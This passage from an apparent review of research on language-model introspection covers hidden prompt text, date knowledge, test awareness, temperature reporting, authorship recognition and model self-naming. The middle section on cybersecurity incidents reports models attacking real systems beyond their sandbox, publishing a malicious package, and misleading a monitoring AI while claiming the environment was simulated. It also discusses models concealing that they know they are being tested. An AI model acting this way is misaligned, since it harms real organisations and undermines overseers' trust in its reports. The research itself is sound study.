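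They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held competing beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might read a text that says it is Rome. The study measured the strength of each belief from the activations and sorted it into three levels. When predicting the level for the belief they had learned, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57% respectively. The comparison isn't fair, because the probe had up to 450 examples to learn from and the models only 30. But it does show that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' scores, perhaps because they indicate how well known the places are.

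*In-Context Neurofeedback* removes such clues by keeping the text fixed. Its task is also harder than reporting activations, because the model has to change them. The model repeats one sentence for 50 turns, gets a score after each, and is told to make the score as high as possible. The score comes from a probe on its activations, for example one that detects positive sentiment, but the model isn't told this. Since the sentence can't change, the model can't raise its score by writing something more cheerful.

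In some sessions the score rewarded positive sentiment, in others negative, and in others it was random. In the sentiment sessions, activations at the middle layer became more positive over time under all three kinds of score, so a study that only rewarded positive sentiment might have reported success. Across four open models and three kinds of probe, 45 of 120 comparisons between opposite rewards showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but every effect was small. Half of these comparisons concerned what the model then said about the sentence, such as whether it was positive. Even the significant differences might partly come from the text, because a run of rising scores could make the activations more positive.

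Lindsey had found that models could change their activations on request. When told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them, though the concept was slightly active even in the second case. But that instruction names the concept, so the model can identify the target without access to its activations. In the neurofeedback task, it has to work out from the scores alone which internal state to change, and the models tested so far can't do this reliably.

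## What its context shows: hidden instructions, the date and whether this is a test

Models report their activations poorly, but they can usually repeat what is in their context. A system prompt might give an assistant a name, today's date, the user's subscription plan and a list of topics to avoid, while the user sees only an empty chat window. The model then has more information on those points than the user does, and it can often answer questions about them by copying from the prompt.

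When a model answers questions about its system prompt, it has an advantage only over people who can't see the prompt. Anyone who reads the same text, including another model, can answer just as well, so a correct report about a system prompt is grounded but isn't introspection under the working definition.

A user can't reliably find out what the hidden text says by asking the model. The operator may have told the model to keep it private, and models sometimes make up instructions they were never given. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the bill, can help.

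### Text the caller didn't write

Companies that sell access to models usually charge for every token the model processes. If a caller sends one short line and is billed for a thousand tokens, someone has probably added text.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), a paper mostly about identifying a model from its answers, also used billed token counts to look for hidden context. In October 2026, Parikh asked dozens of models "What is today's date?" without a system prompt. The bill showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o, 1,247 for Grok 4.7, 243 for Palmyra X5, and 211 each for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Models split text into tokens differently, so GPT-4o's count is only a rough guide to how many tokens the question should take, but that can't plausibly explain a hundredfold difference.

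Grok 4.7's surplus was the same 1,235 tokens on every message Parikh sent. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache, which stores text the system has already processed, so the added text must have been the same each time. Parikh couldn't see the added text. All the calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so it isn't clear whether the developer or OpenRouter added it.

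Some added text disappears when the caller supplies a system prompt. One provider of Kimi K2.5 billed 19 more tokens than other providers for the same message. When Parikh included a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, which suggests that Parikh's prompt replaced the provider's default one.

### Today's date

A model can't work out today's date from its weights. If someone asks it for today's date on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the context and everything else about the two runs is the same, it will give the same answer both times and be wrong at least once. At best, the model can use its training data to estimate the earliest date that today could be.

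In Parikh's audit, four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5) gave the correct date both times they were asked, although the bill covered only 11 tokens. Muse Spark 1.3 did the same with 12 billed tokens. The models could hardly have guessed the date, so it must have reached them without being billed, either as text in the prompt or through some other channel on the server.

GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed for 11 tokens and didn't know the date. They are newer and more capable than GPT-5, but greater capability doesn't help when nobody has supplied the information. A bill much larger than expected is good evidence of added text, but a bill of the expected size doesn't rule it out.

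### What the text leaves out

Before passing a long conversation to the model, many applications drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and the application drops that message before the user asks for a recipe, the model processes the same tokens as it would for a user who never mentioned an allergy. It might suspect a gap if the user writes "as I said earlier" or if the software leaves a note. Otherwise, it can't tell that messages are missing.

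The context also doesn't show whether a statement in it is true. If the system prompt gives the date as 3 March, the tokens are identical whether the prompt is up to date or a week old. The same goes for a system prompt that gives a false training cutoff date. A model can sometimes catch such an error from other text, such as a search result with a later date, but it then has to judge which source is more likely to be wrong.

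Most people who state the date in a prompt have no reason to give a false one. But testers often put false statements in a prompt to see how a model behaves in a situation that would be expensive or dangerous to create. This makes it hard for a model to know whether a conversation is a test.

### The odds of a test

Whether a conversation is a test depends on who started it and what they will do with the answer, and the text may not show either. Suppose a developer replays a customer's real conversation, unchanged, to see how the model replies. If the arithmetic and sampling are also the same, the model will give the same replies both times. So if the conversation includes the question "Is this a test?", a yes or no answer will be wrong in one of the two runs, however good the model is at spotting tests.

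Most tests aren't exact replays, and they usually leave cues, such as a company that doesn't exist or a problem that is unusually tidy. How much a cue should change the model's estimate depends on how much more often it appears in tests than in real use:

odds of a test after the cue = odds before × *P*(cue | test) / *P*(cue | real use)

Suppose 10% of conversations are tests, and a cue appears in 40% of tests and 5% of real conversations, making it eight times as likely in a test. Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 are tests and 900 are real, so the cue appears in 40 tests and 45 real conversations. A conversation with the cue therefore has about a 47% chance of being a test, so it is still slightly more likely to be real even though the cue is fairly strong.

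A second cue of the same strength would raise the probability to 88%, but only if the two were independent. They often aren't. Someone who invents a company will usually invent its employees too, so a second invented name may add little evidence.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of conversations are tests. If only 1% were, the same cue would bring the probability to 7%. The developer could estimate the true share from its records, but the model doesn't have that figure unless someone supplies it. Otherwise, it has to rely on the impression left by its training, which may have included far more artificial tasks than it will meet in use.

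### Told that it was only an exercise

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as several Claude models did in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems after being led to treat the task as a simulation. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to retrieve hidden data from a practice computer. The prompts set out a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

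The statement in the prompt was false, but the models' contexts soon contained evidence against it. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Before publishing the package, the model had come across many real internet domains. When it reached the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It later treated the security scanners that installed the package as scripted parts of the exercise.

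The model's first doubts about the evidence had some merit. It had been told that it was in an exercise, and one surprising web page shouldn't settle whether that was true. A very thorough simulation would also explain many surprises at once. Someone who has copied a website convincingly may well have copied its security certificate too, so we shouldn't count every realistic detail as independent evidence.

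Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 wasn't weighing the evidence nearly that carefully. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without the preceding context, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way after only 1% of its actions, while it described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72% of them and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

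This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The separate instances had to answer the question, which the original model could ignore, and hadn't read the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. A fairer comparison comes from another incident, in which an internal research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. Its mixed evidence included genuine security certificates and a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds, which it thought too fast for the real internet. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate instances of the same model counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this investigation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

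A fresh copy of a model, with much less of the context, judged the evidence better than the copy that had been working on the task. Something in the rest of the context evidently biased the working copy towards the wrong answer. Anthropic suspects that the model's own earlier activity was part of the cause. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing in its context was a user message reminding it to stay within the task, but only 40% of the time when three more of its own turns followed the reminder.

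### What the models' statements depended on

The context contained evidence of a real internet, and the separate instances show that the model could read it. To test whether Mythos 5's statements and actions depended on that evidence, the researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details, to the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. They then ran the model again from that point. The share of runs in which its reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45%.

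The evidence therefore affected what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet did change its behaviour. The model then never tried to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

In the internal research model, the written conclusion had a much stronger effect. That model had eventually recognised a real company's name and called off its attack. When the researchers replayed the end of the run, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

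The researchers also paused Mythos 5's run at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. The system it was connected to was real throughout. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might have real effects. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900. It fell almost to zero after the software first compacted the context, then rose to about 40% after the second compaction. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply would be a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

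These results led Anthropic to change its explanation. Its first account, published in July, covered three incidents found among 141,006 test runs and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such a strong claim about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language produced descriptions of a real environment. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model's internal representation of the situation differed from what it wrote.

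Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company even though its reasoning recognised that the company was real. The company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed that it was part of the exercise. The prompt didn't state which systems the model was allowed to attack, and knowing that the company was real didn't settle whether the model had permission. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

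Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the case in a simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

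When a model writes that its surroundings are simulated, it may have weighed the evidence, or it may have settled on the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task. Its reasoning looks much the same in both cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning even misled another AI system, which was monitoring for reckless behaviour, into accepting that nothing real was at stake.

### Suspecting a test and recognising one

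Newer models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

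The 96% is the share of tests in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was. Because every case was a test, the figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use. A model that raised the possibility in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell the two apart.

To measure that ability, researchers need to know how often the model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so in real use. Suppose it suspects a test in 96% of tests and, as before, 10% of all conversations are tests. The table shows how informative the model's suspicion would then be.

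| Real conversations in which it suspects a test | Probability that a conversation it suspects is a test |
|---|---|
| 96% | 10% |
| 48% | 18% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 2% | 84% |

In the top row, suspicion carries no information, because the probability of a test is 10% with or without it. In the third row, suspicion is eight times more likely in a test than in real use, like the cue in the earlier example. If a model gives a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can calculate an AUROC, but they again need both test conversations and real ones.

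The incidents give a little evidence about the missing rate, since Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated after most of its actions. But it had been told that it was offline and given a fictional scenario, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often it would suspect a test while helping someone with a spreadsheet.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. It includes 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use. The researchers reran the evaluations for each model so that the transcripts would reflect that model's own behaviour. They took the real conversations from public collections and links that people had shared.

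A model could do better than chance here just by noticing which transcripts are chats. Chats make up 315 of the 413 evaluations but only 188 of the 333 real conversations, and the rest are mostly coding sessions in which the model works as an agent. A model that labelled every chat an evaluation and everything else real use would be right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything an evaluation, so it makes sense to score the chats and the agent sessions separately. A model might also use the replies as a cue, if it notices that those in the evaluation transcripts resemble its own writing and those in the public ones don't. And a model that answers well when asked about a finished transcript may never raise the question while it is working.

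Other evidence suggests that models can detect real differences between tests and ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish the two, and O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes frontier models as highly reliable at telling them apart. That reliability applies to the tests people have written, with whatever cues they contain, and would disappear if a test exactly replayed ordinary use.

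A model may notice more than it writes down. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 didn't always say when it was aware of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, the company also used interpretability tools to look for this awareness in the activations. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge scored each transcript from an automated audit from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

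The 43% and AISI's 96% don't conflict, since a model can consider that it is being tested without this affecting what it does. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how, or how much, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's choices. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether test results will hold up in real use needs to measure these effects for each new model, and can't do so by counting how often the model mentions tests.

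## What its own text shows: sampling temperature and authorship

The text a model has already written can also be evidence about the model. An erratic reply, for example, might suggest that the sampling temperature is high. But an outsider can read the same reply, so a model that draws the right conclusion from it may not be introspecting.

### A setting that acts last

For each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, the software picks it with probability

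*P*(*i*) = e^(*u*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*u*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one evens them out.

The software applies the temperature only after the model has computed its activations and scores, so both are the same at any temperature for the first word of a reply. After that, the temperature can affect the activations only by changing which words are chosen, so two runs that produce the same words have the same activations, even at different temperatures.

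The person or program calling the model usually sets the temperature, so they don't need to ask the model about it. Some models don't let callers set it, including nine that Dai and Fan (2026) tested repeatedly in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*.

### Sentences about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can report its sampling temperature by a modest form of introspection. They used Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, which accepts temperatures from 0 to 2. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, its answer was usually that it had none, and sometimes treated the question as one about body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants, consider what the sentence suggested about its temperature, and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW".

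At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and judged its temperature "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged its temperature "HIGH". Both judgments were right, but these are selected examples. Comșa and Shanahan wanted to clarify a concept, so they didn't measure accuracy. They note that the model was sometimes wrong.

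The two correct reports fit the paper's definition of introspection because a causal process links them to the temperature. The temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its answer. The paper contrasts this with a case in which Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. The model can't have done so, and the paper attributes the claim to imitation of human writers.

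Song and colleagues, in their paper on privileged self-access, tested whether such reports follow the temperature or only the style. They gave the elephant task to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which produced 567 sentences per model.

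Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, even when the sampling temperature was the opposite. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second study, Song and colleagues used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the answers of the model that wrote each sentence with those of judges that saw the request and the finished sentence. Some judges were the same model in a new conversation, and others were different models. Neither the writing models nor the judges did better than chance, and the writing models were no more accurate than the other models.

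The first study largely explains these scores. A model that answers "HIGH" after every crazy sentence and "LOW" after every factual one will be right about half the time if the temperature is high in half the cases. Scores this low also limit what the comparison can show about privileged access, because if no model can tell the temperature from a single sentence, the model that wrote it has little chance of doing better than the others. A test on longer texts would be more informative, because the temperature would affect more words.

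### Right without self-knowledge

A model can even report its temperature correctly without using any evidence about it. In this invented example, someone asks a model to describe its temperature in one word. One word meaning "low" has a score of 2, and a hundred words meaning "high" have a score of 0 each. The probability that the model says "low" is then

e^(2/*T*) / (e^(2/*T*) + 100)

| Temperature | Probability of "low" |
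|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99998% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2.6% |

If the temperature is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, the model is right nearly 99% of the time, and its answer carries about 0.91 of a possible 1 bit of information. Yet its activations and scores are the same at both temperatures. The answer is right only because the highest-scoring word happens to mean "low". If that word had meant "high" and the hundred others "low", the model would have been wrong nearly 99% of the time.

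The definitions of introspection disagree about this answer.

| Definition | Does the answer count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes, read literally | The answer is accurate, and the temperature causes it |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | A second model with the same question and training data would have to guess |
| Song and colleagues | No | A third party could prompt the model and infer its temperature just as cheaply |
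| Lindsey | No | Nothing in the model represents the temperature |
| Singh and colleagues | No | The answer doesn't come from a representation of another representation |

Comșa and Shanahan might reasonably object that their own example included a step of reasoning about the temperature, which this one lacks. Under the working definition, the answer counts only if the temperature is an internal state of the model. *In-Context Neurofeedback* includes the sampling process among a model's internal states, but this example is a good reason to keep sampling separate, because it turns identical activations into opposite reports. An easy check for this kind of false success is to ask the question again with the likely and unlikely answers reversed.

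### The trace that temperature leaves

Longer texts do reveal the temperature to someone who has the model's scores. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, looks for the temperature at which the words in a text would have been most probable. At that temperature, the scores of the words that appeared add up to the total that the formula predicts on average:

Σ (score of the chosen word) = Σ (average score expected at *T*)

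Suppose the model in the invented example answers the question many times, and half of its answers are "low". Their average score is then 1. The formula predicts this average when e^(2/*T*) = 100, which gives a temperature of about 0.43. If every answer is "low", the temperature could be 0.1 or 0.2, since both make "low" almost certain. Mikhaylovskiy found the same problem in real texts, where very low temperatures tend to produce identical output.

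With texts of 200 tokens, the estimates were close to the true temperature for most models when the same model wrote the text and supplied the scores, except at very low and very high temperatures. Scores from another model in the same family often worked nearly as well, but for some pairs of models the estimates were almost unrelated to the true temperature. A model's own scores are therefore especially useful evidence about its temperature, and the model already computes them as it writes. But in this method, separate software estimates the temperature, and the model doesn't report anything.

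Some trace of the temperature does reach the model's later activations. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B represents how improbable the latest token was according to its own previous prediction. Higher temperatures produce more improbable tokens. In the base model, predictions grew more confident over the course of a text at low temperatures and less confident at a high temperature. A model might therefore be able to learn to report its temperature from such traces, as other models have learned to report injected concepts. The elephant experiments don't test this, because the style of the sentence gives the models an easier clue.

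*Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper, compares the elephant task to asking someone to write a paragraph and then judge, from the paragraph alone, whether they were anxious when they wrote it. The person may well be right, but could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way. A model could also reason from another model's sentence and wrongly present the conclusion as being about itself. Comșa and Shanahan recognise that any model can continue another's conversation as if it were its own, so they asked for the sentence and the report in a single reply to reduce the problem.

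### Whose text is it?

A model can't establish who wrote a text from the text alone. If a user pastes a text into a new conversation, the model receives the same tokens whoever wrote it. For example, many models would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so the word doesn't show which of them wrote it. At best, a model can judge how likely it would have been to write a given text.

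In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly fail to recognize their own writing. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The researchers then asked every model about all 2,000 texts in two ways.

| Question | Accuracy, shorter texts | Accuracy, longer texts | Baseline |
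|---|---|---|---|
| Did you write this? | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90%, from always saying no |
| Which of these ten models wrote this? | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10%, from guessing |

On the second question, 94% of answers for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, while about half the models never named themselves. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, which may help explain these answers. GPT-5 also sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name, which would stop it from choosing itself even if the text seemed familiar.

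The first question doesn't require a model to know its own name, but the 90% baseline makes its results hard to interpret. Suppose a model claims 30% of its own texts and 12% of everyone else's. Its accuracy is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 88% ≈ 82%

which is almost exactly the average for the shorter texts and well below the baseline. Yet this model claims its own texts two and a half times as often as other texts. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether models can tell who wrote a piece of code, avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on a model's own texts and the accuracy on other texts. Always giving the same answer then scores 50%, and the imaginary model scores 59%. Any recognition in the study by Bai and colleagues was probably weak, though. Every model also scored below 30% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed texts and false claims.

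*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) reports much better results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the version of Llama trained as an assistant. Given 20 of its own short summaries and 20 by people, it correctly judged whether a summary was its own 90% of the time. In a broader comparison, it gave an average probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero that it had written those by people. It also denied having written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it can predict almost word for word, so it doesn't claim every text that is easy to predict. The paper cites earlier work in which base models, unlike some assistants, couldn't identify their own text.

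However, Llama claimed summaries by other assistants and by its own base version about as often as its own. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. A model that claims anything an assistant might have written will do very well when the alternative is a person's text, but will be right only 10% of the time when all the texts come from ten assistants, as in the study by Bai and colleagues.

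The models also differ in how readily they claim to have written a text. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never did so in the yes-or-no test, and GPT-5 explained in one case that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts.

### A familiar style

Llama's answers about authorship varied with style even when Llama had written all the texts. G. had it write summaries as 22 characters and then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. The average probability of a yes was 89% for the librarian's summaries but only 5% for the pirate's. Llama also stopped saying it had written the ordinary assistant's summaries when they were sampled at very high temperatures (2.5 and above).

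When G. had the model answer as one of the characters, it tended to claim that character's summaries as its own, but often made mistakes. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries 97% of the time, while as a dragon it claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time. The characters least like the assistant seemed to judge authorship partly by whether they could predict a text more easily than the ordinary assistant could. G. suggests that these characters treat the assistant as the main alternative author, but hasn't identified a mechanism that would confirm this.

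Models also tend to claim writing they consider good as their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety questions. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other author was much lower in a public ranking based on people's votes. When the other author was stronger, they often did worse than chance because they claimed the better text. A strong model can therefore look good at recognising its own writing when it is only picking the better of two texts.

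Quality doesn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its own text when compared with an equally ranked author. When a model had to choose between two texts, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly so for 17. Choosing between two texts was generally easier than judging one alone, which also helps explain the poor results in the yes-or-no test by Bai and colleagues.

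Training can also improve a model's recognition of its own text. When St. Amand and colleagues trained models to identify their own text in one kind of test, the models generally got better at other kinds too. Two of the three models also tended to rank their own answers higher when acting as judges. But the researchers were also able to train GPT-OSS 20B to claim text written by Qwen 3.0 30B, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. Evidently a model can learn to identify any sufficiently distinctive style as its own.

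A model's internal signals can be more specific to its own text than its answers about authorship are. G. and Lindsey had five assistants read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each predicted the next token most confidently when the answer was its own. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Llama's base version didn't show it. The assistant version of Llama therefore responds differently to its own text than to other assistants', even though it readily claims their summaries as its own. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise found signals of a model's own authorship in nearly every layer.

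### Remembering having written

In a new conversation, a model's only trace of having written a text is whatever training left in its weights. In the conversation where it wrote the text, it also has stored intermediate results from before it began writing, which can include a plan. G. and Lindsey found that when they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food, it had largely settled on one before writing its first word.

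To test whether the model uses such plans to recognise its own words, they sometimes began its answer to that request with "Haggis is". The model completed the answer and then reported whether someone else had inserted the beginning. They did the same with other topics, such as sports and chemical elements. In the five topics where the model reliably detected short insertions, it gave a probability between 56% and 99% that the beginning wasn't its own.

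G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored results for "Think of a food" with those for a request to describe haggis. The text in the conversation stayed the same, but the stored plan now fitted the inserted words. The probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. When the model had instead chosen its own topic and they swapped in a plan for a different one, it wrongly reported an insertion for all eight topics they tried, though the result depended on when they made the swap.

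The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model seems to compare the text with the stored plan only when it has to report on the text. Changing only the signal that tracks surprising words didn't change the verdict, so that signal apparently plays no part. Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word "bread" fits this account, because Claude was more likely to accept the word if an injected concept had made it look intended.

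This report depends on information that an outsider can't get from the text, whereas recognising a style doesn't. The same words led to opposite verdicts when only the stored results changed, so the report meets the working definition of introspection. G. and Lindsey showed this only in one older model, with simple prompts.

Even so, the model has a trace of what it was going to write, not a record of having written it. After the swaps, it accepted words the researchers had inserted and disowned words it had chosen itself. If someone inserts exactly what the model was about to write, the text will match its stored plan, and comparing the two can't reveal the insertion.

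## Which model it is

In the authorship tests, GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name. This is an easy mistake because the developer chooses a model's name, and the model's computation doesn't depend on that choice. If a company sold the same weights under two names, the model would give both groups of customers the same name in matched runs. A model can give the right name only if someone has put that name into its training or context.

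### Three ways to learn a name

A model can pick up a name from ordinary training text. The web contains much writing by and about assistants, so a model that learns to talk like an assistant may also learn to call itself by a famous assistant's name. For a while after ChatGPT came out, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. Developers counter this with identity training, in which the model learns from examples of itself giving its proper name. Operators can also state a name in the system prompt.

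These sources can conflict, and when they do, models often follow the system prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" without a system prompt, and both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. The researchers then told each model, in one line of the system prompt, either its real identity or a rival's. Each model wrote one of two model names after each word in a list that included "me" and "them". The table shows how often the pairings matched the model's real identity, where 50% would mean no association.

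| Model and rival | Told its real identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, paired with Gemini | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, paired with Claude | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paired with GPT | 81.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, paired with Claude | 76.9% | 4.3% |

Only Gemini, when told it was GPT, came close to being undecided. The models also tended to link positive words with whichever name they were given, even "Kingo", which the researchers invented. Just mentioning a name didn't explain this, because "You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT". These are older models, and more identity training might make newer ones harder to rename.

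### A sweep of 190 models

To find out what name a model's weights supply, researchers have to remove the system prompt. Leaving it blank is not always enough, because the companies that run models sometimes add their own. In 2026, a researcher who wanted to ask many models who they were started with 238 models on OpenRouter. Like Parikh, who also used OpenRouter, the researcher screened providers by their token counts. If a message such as "hi" came to more than about ten tokens, including formatting, the researcher took that as a sign of hidden text.

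This left 180 models with at least one apparently clean provider. The researcher sent all of each model's requests to one of these providers and ran ten more open models separately, for a total of 190. The check can't detect text that providers add without counting it, which is apparently how some OpenAI models received the date.

Each model answered eight questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, for 320 answers per model. Another model extracted the name from each answer. A name counted as wrong only if it didn't match the model's family, so a GPT model that gave the wrong version number still counted as right.

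About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, or at most three times. Over all models, about 8% of answers were wrong. The first figure sounds more alarming than it is. If a model gives a wrong name once in 320 answers on average, and its answers are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in the sweep is

1 − (319/320)³²⁰ ≈ 63%

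The 8% is much higher than the median because some models gave wrong names very often. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong 88% of the time and used more than a dozen names, each in fewer than half of its wrong answers. It seems to have no settled name, whereas other models consistently used the same wrong one.

Wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them only in Chinese. Qwen2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, never gave them in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. The rates probably differ because the language of the question is part of the context, and different assistants are prominent in different languages. DeepSeek is more likely to be the assistant in Chinese text than in English text. Identity training mostly in one language may also carry over poorly to others, which would explain the Qwen results, but the sweep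 didn't test this.

The researcher also asked leading questions ("Are you X?"), with three invented names as controls. Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. A "yes" to such a question is therefore weaker evidence of the name a model usually gives itself than an answer to "Who are you?"

### Why Kimi calls itself Claude

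The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among the most consistent in which wrong name they gave. When Kimi K2, its later version K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, that name was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Asked "What should I call you?", one replied "You can call me Claude" and added that Anthropic had chosen the name.

One explanation is distillation, training one model on the output of another. If the training examples include Claude introducing itself, the new model can learn to introduce itself the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). If the accusation is right, Moonshot had plenty of text from which a model could learn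 to answer as Claude.

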